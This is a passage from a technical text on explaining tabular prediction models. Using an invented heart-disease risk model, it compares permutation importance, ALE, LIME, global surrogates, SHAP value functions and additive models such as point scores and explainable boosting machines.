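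One remedy for permutation importance is to shuffle a column only among people who are similar in the other columns. In the example risk model, shuffling age only among people with the same blood pressure status adds 0.0065 to the error, compared with 0.0078 when age is shuffled among everyone. The score falls because blood pressure carries some information about age. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that in a linear model with two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, this conditional shuffling multiplies the importance of each input by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves only 19% of the importance, so two strong predictors can rank below a weak one that is uncorrelated with either.

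Researchers disagree about which error is worse. According to Zhu and Apley, Hooker and colleagues recommended conditional shuffling in 2021 because it avoids impossible records. Zhu and Apley consider the underestimate just as concerning. The two scores also suit different purposes. Conditional shuffling estimates how much accuracy would be lost if the analyst dropped the column and refitted the model, which helps a clinic decide whether it can do without a blood test. It is a poor guide to how strongly the existing network responds to that test.

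### Accumulated local effects

Curves can instead average the predictions only over people who really have the value v, but they then include the effects of other inputs that vary with the one plotted. In the example risk model, the average log-odds are 1.18 higher for people with high blood pressure than for everyone else, but the model adds only 0.5 for high blood pressure. The remaining 0.68 comes from age.

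Apley's accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both this confusion and most impossible records. The analyst divides the range of column j into intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁ and so on. For each person in interval k, the analyst moves the value to the interval's upper boundary and then to its lower one, keeps everything else as it is, and takes the difference between the two predictions. These differences are averaged within each interval and added up from the lowest interval to the one that contains v:

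ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [F(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − F(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)] − constant

The inner sum runs over the nₖ people in interval k, and the constant centres the curve at zero. For an interval from 68 to 72 years, the method uses only people of about 70, so their heart rates are realistic for that age. Each difference compares two predictions for the same person, so the effects of other variables cancel unless they interact with age. For blood pressure in the example risk model, every difference is 0.5, so the result is also 0.5. In Apley's simulation, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions.

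ALE also takes less computation. It needs two predictions per person, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) illustrates a typical set-up, with 20 intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of people.

But ALE is still an average, so it can hide interactions, as partial dependence does. It also needs the values to be in some order. For a column without a natural order, such as employment status, Wright and colleagues describe arranging the categories by how similar their members are in the other columns, so the curve's shape depends partly on that arrangement. The choice between the two plots does not always matter. In the heart disease data, their curves for age had similar shapes, even though age was strongly correlated with other columns.

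### LIME: a simple model around one person

ICE curves change one variable at a time. Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) change many at once and summarise the results for one person in a short linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it as a search for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [F(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered record and z′ is a simplified yes/no version of it. The proximity weight π(z) is larger for records closer to the person's own, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas.

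The software generates several thousand altered records and obtains the network's prediction for each. It then weights the records by their proximity to the person's record, selects a few columns with the lasso (a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero), and fits a weighted linear regression to those columns. The coefficients of this final regression are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the person's record, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring how well the formula matches the network's predictions for the altered records and showing the result to the user.

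The example risk model has only eight possible records, so LIME does not need to sample or drop columns. An unweighted linear fit to all eight log-odds gives coefficients of 1.8 for age, 1.1 for smoking and 0.5 for blood pressure, the same as integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. LIME's coefficients need not add up to the network's prediction. For the older smoker with high blood pressure, the fitted formula gives log-odds of −0.75, while the network gives −0.6. The fit accounts for 98% of the variation in log-odds across the eight records, but it does not show the interaction.

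Weighting the records by their closeness to this person changes the coefficients. In the tabular version that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a record that differs from the person in m columns has the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. They give the default width as the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which is 1.5 here.

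| Kernel width | Age | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (default) | 1.83 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Approaching zero | 2.10 | 1.40 | 0.50 |

As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach the gradients for this person, which are the effects of changing one variable at a time. KernelSHAP fits a similar regression with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

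The default is much closer to the unweighted fit than to the narrow limit, and not only in this example. With the default width, a record that differs from the person in every column still has a weight of exp(−2/3), about half that of an exact match, regardless of the number of columns. The supposedly local explanation therefore draws on records from the entire range of the data.

### Why LIME's answers vary

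Users can narrow the kernel, but Garreau and von Luxburg advise against very small widths. On a wine dataset, some coefficients changed sign as the width varied, and all of them vanished as it approached zero. They probably vanished because the software applies a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. When the kernel is very narrow, neighbouring records have almost no weight and the penalty dominates. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), which analyses a simplified version of LIME, also notes that penalties make coefficients more likely to disappear. The table above involves no penalty.

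For numeric columns, the software by default splits the range into four bins with equal numbers of people and records only whether an altered value falls in the same bin as the person's. Two people whose values fall in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, a column's LIME coefficient is the model's slope for that column multiplied by the difference between the mean value in the person's bin and the average of the other three bins' means.

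Suppose systolic blood pressure is spread evenly from 100 to 180 and each unit adds 0.02 to the log-odds. The four bins have averages of 110, 130, 150 and 170. A person with a reading of 139 is in the second bin. The other three bins average 143.3, so the coefficient is 0.02 × (130 − 143.3), or about −0.27. For a person at 141, it is +0.27. With five bins, both people fall in the middle bin and the coefficient is zero. Yet the model treats the two readings almost identically, and higher blood pressure always raises its prediction. The coefficients correctly compare one bin with the others, but a doctor who saw the −0.27 would probably conclude that the patient's blood pressure was protective, or that the model treated it as protective.

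Repeated LIME runs differ because each draws a new random sample. In the example risk model, sampling the eight kinds of record at random makes the unweighted age coefficient vary by about 0.04 between runs with 50 samples, and by about 0.004 with 5,000. This variation all comes from the interaction, which the linear formula cannot fit. Larger tables and narrower kernels need more samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. The simplest way to check for it is to run LIME several times.

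However, explanations that agree between runs can still be unfaithful to the network. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained networks with four hidden layers on eight datasets. When they used a linear formula, repeated explanations had average similarities of at least 0.98 out of 1. But the formula's R², the share of variation in the network's local predictions that it reproduced, ranged from 0.89 on a diabetes dataset down to 0.24. On a housing dataset, the similarity was 0.999 but the R² was 0.30.

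Their variant replaces the linear formula with a decision tree that has softened splits. It had a higher R² on seven of the eight datasets, but on several of them its explanations varied more between runs, and a tree is harder to summarise than a list of coefficients. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also list variants that change the sampling, such as DLIME, which uses clusters of real records to remove the randomness.

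LIME also creates records of impossible people. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the software samples each column independently, so the altered records lose the correlations in the data. In the example risk model, young smokers with high blood pressure are 2.4% of the population but 12.5% of the records used in the unweighted fit. A linear formula can therefore score well by matching the network's predictions for people who are rare or do not exist.

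### Copying the whole network as a tree or a set of rules

A global surrogate is a readable model that an analyst trains to imitate the whole network. *ReasonX* (2026) does this in a few lines of code that train a network and fit a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to the network's predicted labels instead of the recorded diagnoses. The approach dates back to at least 1995, the year *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives for TREPAN, a method for extracting trees from networks. *φ-Table* (2025) stresses that such a surrogate describes the fitted model, not the process that generated the data.

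Surrogates are usually scored by fidelity, the share of people for whom the surrogate and the network give the same label. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, because a surrogate can perfectly copy a bad model. Fidelity is easy to inflate when a disease is rare. In the example risk model, no one has a risk above 50%, so if the network assigns "yes" only above 50%, a surrogate that always outputs "no" has a fidelity of 100%.

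Suppose instead that the network flags everyone with a risk above 10%, which is 27.2% of the population. The rule "aged 60 or over" now matches the network's label for 87.2% of people. The rule "aged 60 or over, and a smoker or hypertensive" matches it for everyone. But this second rule gives the same label to people whose risks are 11.9% and 35.4%, so a rule with perfect fidelity to the labels can still discard most of what the network computes about risk.

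More demanding scores compare the predictions themselves. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) suggests R² or rank correlation, and advises analysts to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four criteria for a rule meant to describe such a model. The rule's outputs must have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, must reach 0.8. The age rule's 87.2% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.72. Finally, the rule must keep matching the model after researchers disable the components that the rule does not mention. This last test can expose a rule that matches the model's outputs but not how the model works, though it requires access to the model's internals.

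Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, tried rule extraction on health data, including diabetes data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. They trained a network with two hidden layers and then evolved sets of if-then rules, keeping and recombining those that agreed with the network most often. On the diabetes data, the rule sets averaged between 101 and 197 conditions, too many for most people to follow. When they also favored shorter rule sets, the averages fell to between 6 and 14. The short rule sets predicted diabetes correctly for 71% to 72% of people, compared with 73% to 75% for the network.

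These results show that short rules can predict diabetes nearly as well as the network, but they do not show that the rules describe the network. Two models that are each right for 72% of people could still disagree about as many as 56% of them. Judging the rules as an explanation requires knowing how often they agree with the network on new people, but the published comparisons report accuracy instead.

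Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules without the original data, by feeding the network random values from each column's range. This generally made the rules less accurate on real people. On heart disease data, with a network trained on the middle 80% of the distribution, accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.835. They attribute the loss to the rules copying the network's poor predictions in regions where it had seen little data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a compromise that requires exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

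Surrogates can match a network closely on realistic data and still disagree with one another. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used neural networks to copy other networks trained on American census tables. Under one copying method, the copies matched the originals on more than 91% of cases. Some pairs of copies with similarly high fidelity gave conflicting predictions for up to 10% of individuals. A patient's explanation could therefore depend on which of several equally good surrogates the analyst fitted.

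## Shapley values and the choices behind a SHAP plot

To divide the 0.6 that age and smoking share in the example risk model, SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley's rule shares a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the columns and the payout is the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier attempts to apply the rule to predictions and called the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, many people now regard SHAP as the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions.

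### The formula and what it leaves open

Imagine that the columns join a group one at a time, in random order. Each column receives the change in the payout at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If T is a group of columns (a coalition), v(T) its payout and m the number of columns, the Shapley value of column i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

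The sum runs over every coalition T that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T join before i. With three columns, the fraction is 1/3 when T is empty or contains both other columns, and 1/6 when T contains only one of them.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, and the Shapley value is the only rule that has all of them. Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole payout. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. The dummy property means that a player who never adds anything gets zero. Linearity means that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game. Lundberg and Lee use a different list. Its most distinctive property is consistency, which means that a column's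 attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the column adds at least as much as before to every coalition. They considered symmetry redundant, but the uniqueness proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a restricted form of it.

These properties all concern the payout function v, and a neural network does not come with one. It needs a value in every column and cannot make a prediction for "60 or over, everything else unknown". The analyst has to supply a value function, which defines the prediction when only the columns in T are known. Most software uses one of two definitions:

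- The marginal version keeps the person's values in T, fills in the other columns from each person in a background sample, and averages the predictions.
- The conditional version averages the predictions only over people who share the person's values in T.

For the older smoker with high blood pressure in the example risk model, the two versions give these log-odds:

| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
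|---|---|---|
| None | −3.012 | −3.012 |
| Age | −2.040 | −1.920 |
| Smoking | −2.180 | −2.180 |
| Blood pressure | −2.692 | −2.260 |
| Age, smoking | −0.920 | −0.800 |
| Age, blood pressure | −1.720 | −1.720 |
| Smoking, blood pressure | −1.860 | −1.300 |
| All three | −0.600 | −0.600 |

In the marginal column, adding blood pressure always raises the log-odds by 0.32, which is its coefficient of 0.5 times the distance between this person's value of 1 and the population average of 0.36. In the conditional column, it adds 0.752 when it joins first, 0.88 after smoking, and only 0.2 once age is known. High blood pressure makes it more likely that the person is older, and this information has no further value when the age is already known. Applying the weights of 1/3 and 1/6 gives the Shapley values:

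| Value function | Age | Smoking | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.116 | 0.976 | 0.320 | 2.412 |
| Conditional | 0.917 | 0.997 | 0.497 | 2.412 |

Each row adds up to the difference between this person's log-odds of −0.6 and the average of −3.012, but age is the largest contributor in one row and smoking in the other.

### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact calculation needs a value for every coalition, and each added column doubles their number. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids the full list by turning the problem into a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. Each coalition is one row of the regression, with a 1 for every known column and a 0 for every unknown one, and the outcome is v(T). The weight of a coalition is

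(m − 1) / [C(m, |T|) × |T| × (m − |T|)]

where C(m, |T|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to match the average prediction and the person's own. With these weights, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the example, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3. With thirty columns, a coalition of one column weighs about 40 million times as much as a coalition of fifteen. Aas and colleagues explain that the software therefore draws a sample of coalitions in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to that.

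KernelSHAP works on any model, including a neural network, and uses the marginal value function. It can be slow because explaining one patient with 2,000 sampled coalitions and 100 background people takes 200,000 predictions.

DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's results over the background sample, works only on neural networks. It is much faster but only approximates the marginal values. For the first of the four-unit networks that reproduce the example risk model, the approximation happens to be exact. The second network predicts the same risk as the first for every person, but DeepLIFT's rescale rule yields 0.972 for age and 1.120 for smoking. DeepLIFT therefore ranks age and smoking in opposite orders for two networks with identical predictions, and DeepSHAP inherits this fault. KernelSHAP uses only the predictions, so it would give both networks the same values, apart from sampling noise.

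TreeSHAP cannot explain a neural network, because it works through the branches of decision trees. If an analyst fits a tree to imitate the network and runs TreeSHAP on it, the result explains the tree rather than the network. For tree models, TreeSHAP is fast and has no sampling noise, but it comes in two versions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies the interventional version as an unbiased way to calculate marginal Shapley values from a background sample, and the path-dependent version as a biased estimate of conditional ones. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP in the standard software package are designed to calculate different quantities. If a paper compares a network's KernelSHAP plot with a boosted tree's TreeSHAP plot, the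 differences may therefore come from the definitions of the Shapley values as well as from the models.

### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose the network ignores blood pressure, so that the coefficient for blood pressure in the example risk model is 0 instead of 0.5. For the same person, the marginal SHAP value of blood pressure is then 0, but the conditional value is 0.237. The conditional value is not zero because the network uses age, and learning that someone has high blood pressure raises the chance that they are 60 or over from 40% to 67%.

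Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but approximated them with marginal ones because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right definition. They reason that the input columns cause the model's output, however age and blood pressure are related in the body. An analyst who wants to know what one input does should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution, which is the marginal calculation. In their simplest counterexample to the conditional version, a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, so the conditional version divides the credit equally between them.

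The same thing happens with survey data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 NHANES participants with a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal Shapley value was zero for everyone. When they included it among the columns to explain, conditional Shapley values gave it credit and reduced the credit of the columns the model used.

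The first argument for conditional values is that the marginal version can create impossible records. In a census example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), the calculation can combine "never married" with "husband". Partial dependence has the same problem, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against using such records in explanations. Aas and colleagues add that when only some columns are known, the conditional expectation is the best guess at the prediction by squared error. They warn that explanations that assume independent columns can be very wrong for observational data, where columns are rarely independent.

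Chen and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support each side with an experiment. In the first, they explained a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, then set each applicant's most important columns to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a column's marginal value is its coefficient times the person's distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the column is set to its average.

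The second experiment, which is closer to epidemiology, used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal values also spread the credit when the model was an elastic net, a regression that shares its weights among correlated genes. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore fit a different model instead of switching to conditional values.

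The case for marginal Shapley values is stronger when the goal is faithfulness to the network. A conditional attribution of 0.237 to an unused column correctly describes the network and the population together, but most readers of a SHAP plot would take it to describe the network alone. Conditional values are still useful for checking whether the remaining columns carry information about ethnicity after an insurer removes it from a model.

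Conditional values are also harder to calculate. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues point out that almost nobody in a dataset will have a height of exactly 5.879 feet, so there are too few matching people to average over. Researchers can instead assume a distribution, or train another model to fill in the missing columns or predict the network's average output, but each approach can introduce errors that are hard to detect. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained networks for this step. Researchers have not settled which version to use. That paper describes the conditional version as standard, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the marginal version as the default for tree models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets columns as the marginal version does but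 restricts the calculation to regions where real data are dense.

Sometimes the analyst can avoid the choice by grouping correlated columns. If age and blood pressure form a single player in the example, the pair receives 1.436 and smoking 0.976 under both definitions, because smoking is independent of the pair. Aas and colleagues also propose reporting combined values for groups of dependent columns. However, the plot then no longer separates age from blood pressure, which may be the comparison the reader wanted.

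### What a published plot often leaves unstated

*A machine learning–based risk prediction framework for atypical hyperplasia and endometrial cancer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical clinical use of SHAP. The researchers trained a neural network on records of postmenopausal women and presented SHAP plots of its six predictors. In the main text, they state that the values are contributions to the predicted probability, but they do not report the SHAP algorithm, the background sample or the number of samples, any of which could change the plots.

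The scale alone can change which variable ranks first. For the older smoker with high blood pressure, the marginal values on the log-odds scale are 1.116 for age and 0.976 for smoking. On the probability scale, they are 11.3 percentage points for age, 13.0 for smoking and 3.8 for blood pressure, so smoking overtakes age. Readers who mistake the scale will also misjudge the size of an effect. In an example by Padmanabhan and colleagues, one patient's values add up to −0.19 on the probability scale, which means that the patient's risk is 19 percentage points below average. On the log-odds scale, the same sum would mean that the odds are 17% lower.

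The background sample determines what "average" means. If it contains only people aged 60 or over, the same patient's age gets 0, smoking 1.12 and blood pressure 0.20. Chen and colleagues recommend restricting the background this way to explain why an older man's risk differs from that of other older men. An unstated background can also create false findings. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020), a small network seemed to have lower SHAP values when its inputs were correlated. The difference almost disappeared when the explainer used the background data from the uncorrelated experiment.

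For survey data, the analyst must also decide whether the background represents the respondents or the population. The standard formula in the 2022 survey averages all background rows equally. Suppose that people aged 60 or over are 60% of the respondents but 40% of the population, which is about the same degree of over-representation as Louisiana's survey has for people aged 65 and over. With unweighted respondents as the background, the patient's values become 0.744 for age, 1.024 for smoking and 0.280 for blood pressure. Age falls to second place although neither the patient nor the network has changed. A weighted average corrects this. If w_b is the survey weight of background person b, and the other columns come from that person, then

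v(T) = Σ w_b F(x_T, x_b) / Σ w_b

An analyst whose software does not accept weights can draw background people with probabilities proportional to their weights.

SHAP treats each one-hot column as a separate player, which causes a different problem. It creates impossible combinations, as shuffling does, and can give a retired person a positive attribution for not being a student. In a chart, employment becomes half a dozen short bars instead of one longer one. Summing the columns' attributions for each person fixes the chart but still relies on predictions for impossible combinations. It is better to treat the whole block as one player, as *groupShapley* (2021) does for groups of columns, or to replace values in the original employment column before one-hot coding it.

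Imputed values look like real answers in a SHAP plot. Suppose an older person refused to say whether they smoke. If the analyst fills in "non-smoker", smoking gets an attribution of −0.244, as though not smoking had lowered this person's risk, while filling in "smoker" gives +0.976. Multiple imputation creates several completed tables with different plausible values. If 20% of them have "smoker", the average attribution is 0, which is sensible for an unknown answer, but the analyst has to compute SHAP values in every completed table to get this average. Li and colleagues used multiple imputation, but their main text does not specify which completed data the SHAP plots describe.

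Finally, the size of the background sample matters even when the analyst evaluates every coalition. If the analyst draws 100 background people at random from the invented population, smoking ranks above age in about 11% of draws. With 1,000 people, this almost never happens. Chen and colleagues consider random selection safe for large background samples and suggest clustering for small ones, so that a few rows cover more of the data. Repeating the calculation with a new background takes little effort and shows whether the order of the bars is stable.

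### From one person's values to a ranking

Most SHAP papers also include a chart of global importance. Wright and colleagues give the usual formula, which averages the absolute values over all n people:

Importanceⱼ = (1/n) × (|φⱼ for person 1| + … + |φⱼ for person n|)

For the example risk model, the average computed from marginal Shapley values on the log-odds scale is 0.78 for age, 0.33 for smoking and 0.23 for blood pressure. With survey data, this average must be weighted too, even if the background data are already weighted.

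Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect. The ranking also depends heavily on how common each characteristic is. For a yes/no column with log-odds coefficient b, prevalence q and no interactions, the mean absolute SHAP value is 2 × |b| × q × (1 − q). A strong risk factor that few people have will therefore rank low.

In the endometrial cancer study, for example, Li and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, in which a raised level of the tumour marker CA19-9 had an odds ratio of 6.3, compared with 4.3 for postmenopausal bleeding. But only 7% of the women had a raised CA19-9, while 52% had bleeding. Applying the formula to the regression gives 0.73 for bleeding, 0.51 for a blood flow signal on ultrasound, 0.24 for CA19-9 and 0.17 for CA125, another tumour marker. The network's SHAP chart had these four predictors in the same order. Li and colleagues cite the markers'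 lower importance to suggest that the markers are supplementary rather than primary indicators. Yet for a woman whose CA19-9 is raised, the regression gives that result more weight than it gives bleeding. The chart ranks variables by how much they move predictions across the whole group, not by how much a positive result should concern a doctor.

A beeswarm plot, which has one dot per person for each variable, preserves the direction and spread of the SHAP values. In the example, smoking's SHAP value is 0.976 for older smokers and 0.736 for younger smokers. The plot shows that something modifies the effect of smoking, but the gap is only 0.24, while the model's interaction is 0.6. Much of the interaction is in the SHAP values for age and in the average to which SHAP compares each person.

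### Interactions

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) links SHAP values to a decomposition of the prediction into terms for single columns, pairs and larger groups. Each column's SHAP value includes its own term and half of every pair term that involves it. For the older smoker with high blood pressure, the individual terms are 0.972 for age and 0.832 for smoking. Their pair term is 0.288, so each gets another 0.144, for totals of 1.116 and 0.976. An ordinary SHAP plot shows only the totals, and a reader cannot recover the pair term from them.

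The Shapley interaction index calculates the pair term directly. For columns i and j, it is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (m − |T| − 2)! / (m − 1)! ] × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither column. The second bracket is the effect of adding both columns minus the effects of adding each alone. For age and smoking, it equals 0.288 whether or not blood pressure is known. This is the model's coefficient of 0.6 times the person's distances from the two averages, 0.6 for age and 0.8 for smoking. The index is zero for the other two pairs, which correctly reflects the model.

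Wright and colleagues note that TreeSHAP measures such interactions directly in tree models. For a network, the analyst has to estimate them from coalitions. The index also depends on the earlier choices. On the probability scale, age and blood pressure have an interaction of 2.9 percentage points for this person, although their effects on the log-odds are purely additive. With the conditional value function, their index on the log-odds scale is −0.616, but this measures the overlap in what the two columns reveal about the person, not an interaction in the network.

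### Objections to the mathematics

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) dispute the claim that SHAP is the only method with the desired properties. Shapley's theorem gives a unique division for a given value function, but analysts can choose among many value functions. The results differ so much, they argue, that the uniqueness claim is meaningless. They propose Baseline Shapley, which compares a person with one reference input and has its own uniqueness theorem. In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues reply that every version satisfies the axioms for its own value function, and that any measure of importance must deal with correlated columns somehow. They also object that choosing a single baseline can be arbitrary. They thus defend the use of Shapley values but concede that the axioms do not determine which version an analyst should report.

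Sundararajan and Najmi also found that equal inputs can receive unequal credit. Their model adds two independent columns, each of which can be 1 or 2. If 10% of people have a 2 in the first column and 60% have a 2 in the second, a person with a 2 in both gets 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, even though the model treats the columns identically. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and the rarer value accounts for more of the difference. Their answer is convincing, but it also means that a SHAP value doesn't measure how strongly the model responds to a column.

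*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that sharing out a payout does not match what people want from an explanation, and it advises against the method except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues (2020) dispute the part of this criticism that concerns the two value functions, arguing that each is meaningful for the right purpose. But a patient who wants to know what would have to change for the prediction to be different still cannot read the answer directly from SHAP values.

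The harshest critics of Shapley values use a logical definition of relevance. A column is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some set of column values that guarantees the prediction, and no value can be dropped from that set without losing the guarantee. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant columns and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant columns can rank above relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

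A milder case arises with the 10% risk threshold used earlier for rule extraction, which flags people aged 60 or over who smoke or have high blood pressure. A smoker under 60 with high blood pressure is not flagged, and their age alone guarantees that, so smoking and blood pressure are irrelevant in the logical sense. Yet each gets a marginal SHAP value of 0.043 for the yes/no flag, while age gets −0.357.

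These values still correctly measure what SHAP defines as a feature's contribution. The network flags 27.2% of the population but would flag 40% if everyone smoked, so smoking raises this person's result above the average before age lowers it to zero. The objection is decisive only for readers who take the ranking as a list of the facts that determined the prediction, though many doctors probably do read it that way. It is also unclear how often the worst reversals occur in practice. The proofs show that such functions exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves their frequency to further research.

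## Regression, point scores and additive models that can be read directly

A logistic regression has a separate term for each column, so the analyst can read each column's contribution directly from the model. A neural network has no such terms, so SHAP needs a value function and a background sample to calculate the contributions.

### Coefficients, points and rules

A regression can describe its own calculation exactly and still simplify the pattern it was fitted to. The additive formula closest to the log-odds of the example risk model, averaged over the invented population, is

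log-odds ≈ −4.05 + 1.62A + 1.04S + 0.5H

The coefficient for age includes 0.6 × 0.2 from the interaction, because 20% of people smoke, and the coefficient for smoking includes 0.6 × 0.4, because 40% are aged 60 or over. The formula leaves out 0.6(A − 0.4)(S − 0.2), which no sum of single-column terms can reproduce, so it gives the older smoker with high blood pressure a risk of 29.2% instead of 35.4%.

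An ordinary logistic regression fitted to the recorded outcomes would have coefficients of about 1.73, 1.25 and 0.50 instead. Logistic regression gives more weight to groups whose risk is closer to 50%, which in this population are the older groups. The odds ratio for smoking is 2.8 in the first formula and 3.5 in the second, while the true values are 2.2 below age 60 and 4.1 from age 60 on. Both formulas are readable, but neither gives the correct odds ratio for either age group.

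A point score replaces the coefficients with small whole numbers that a doctor can add up without a computer. Dividing the coefficients 1.62, 1.04 and 0.5 by 0.5 and rounding gives three points for age, two for smoking and one for high blood pressure.

| Points | Share of population | Actual risk | Risk from −4.05 + 0.5 × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
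| 2 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 19.2% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 35.4% | 26.0% |

Looking up the actual risk for each total works much better than using the formula. Only older smokers can score five or six, so the risks listed for those two totals include the interaction. The score merges two groups with different risks, because younger smokers with high blood pressure (6.3%) and older non-smokers without it (7.6%) both have three points.

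A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. For the example risk model, a short list could assign a risk of 31% if the person is 60 or over and smokes, otherwise 10% if the person is 60 or over, and otherwise 2.5%. This list captures the interaction but ignores blood pressure. Because of the order, the second rule applies only to older people who do not smoke.

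### One curve per column

A regression assumes that each extra year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds. A generalized additive model drops this assumption by replacing each coefficient with a curve, and it can also include terms for pairs of columns:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The last sum runs over the selected pairs. A line graph can show each f, and a heat map can show each pair term. In the example risk model, adding the single pair term 0.6(A − 0.4)(S − 0.2) to the additive formula recovers the original function exactly.

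Curves can be more accurate than ranges chosen by experts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used an additive model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.01 when age and other measurements were entered in ranges that doctors had defined for an earlier regression. Splines, which are curves made of smooth pieces joined together, were closer to logistic regression in accuracy and missed some of the detail.

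Restricting interactions to pairs can also reduce accuracy. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that additive models perform worse where interactions among many columns dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data. Thirty columns allow 4,060 groups of three, and a flat heat map cannot show a three-way term. Another option is to learn each curve with its own small neural network, which keeps the model additive.

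### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, which means adding many small corrections one after another. Caruana (2020) outlines the fitting of pairs, and InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of the main software, describes the loop for single columns. The whole procedure is roughly as follows:

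1. Divide each numeric column into bins and give every bin a score of zero. For a column of categories, each category is a bin.
2. Start everyone at the average risk, and subtract this prediction from each person's outcome, coded 0 or 1. The difference is the residual.
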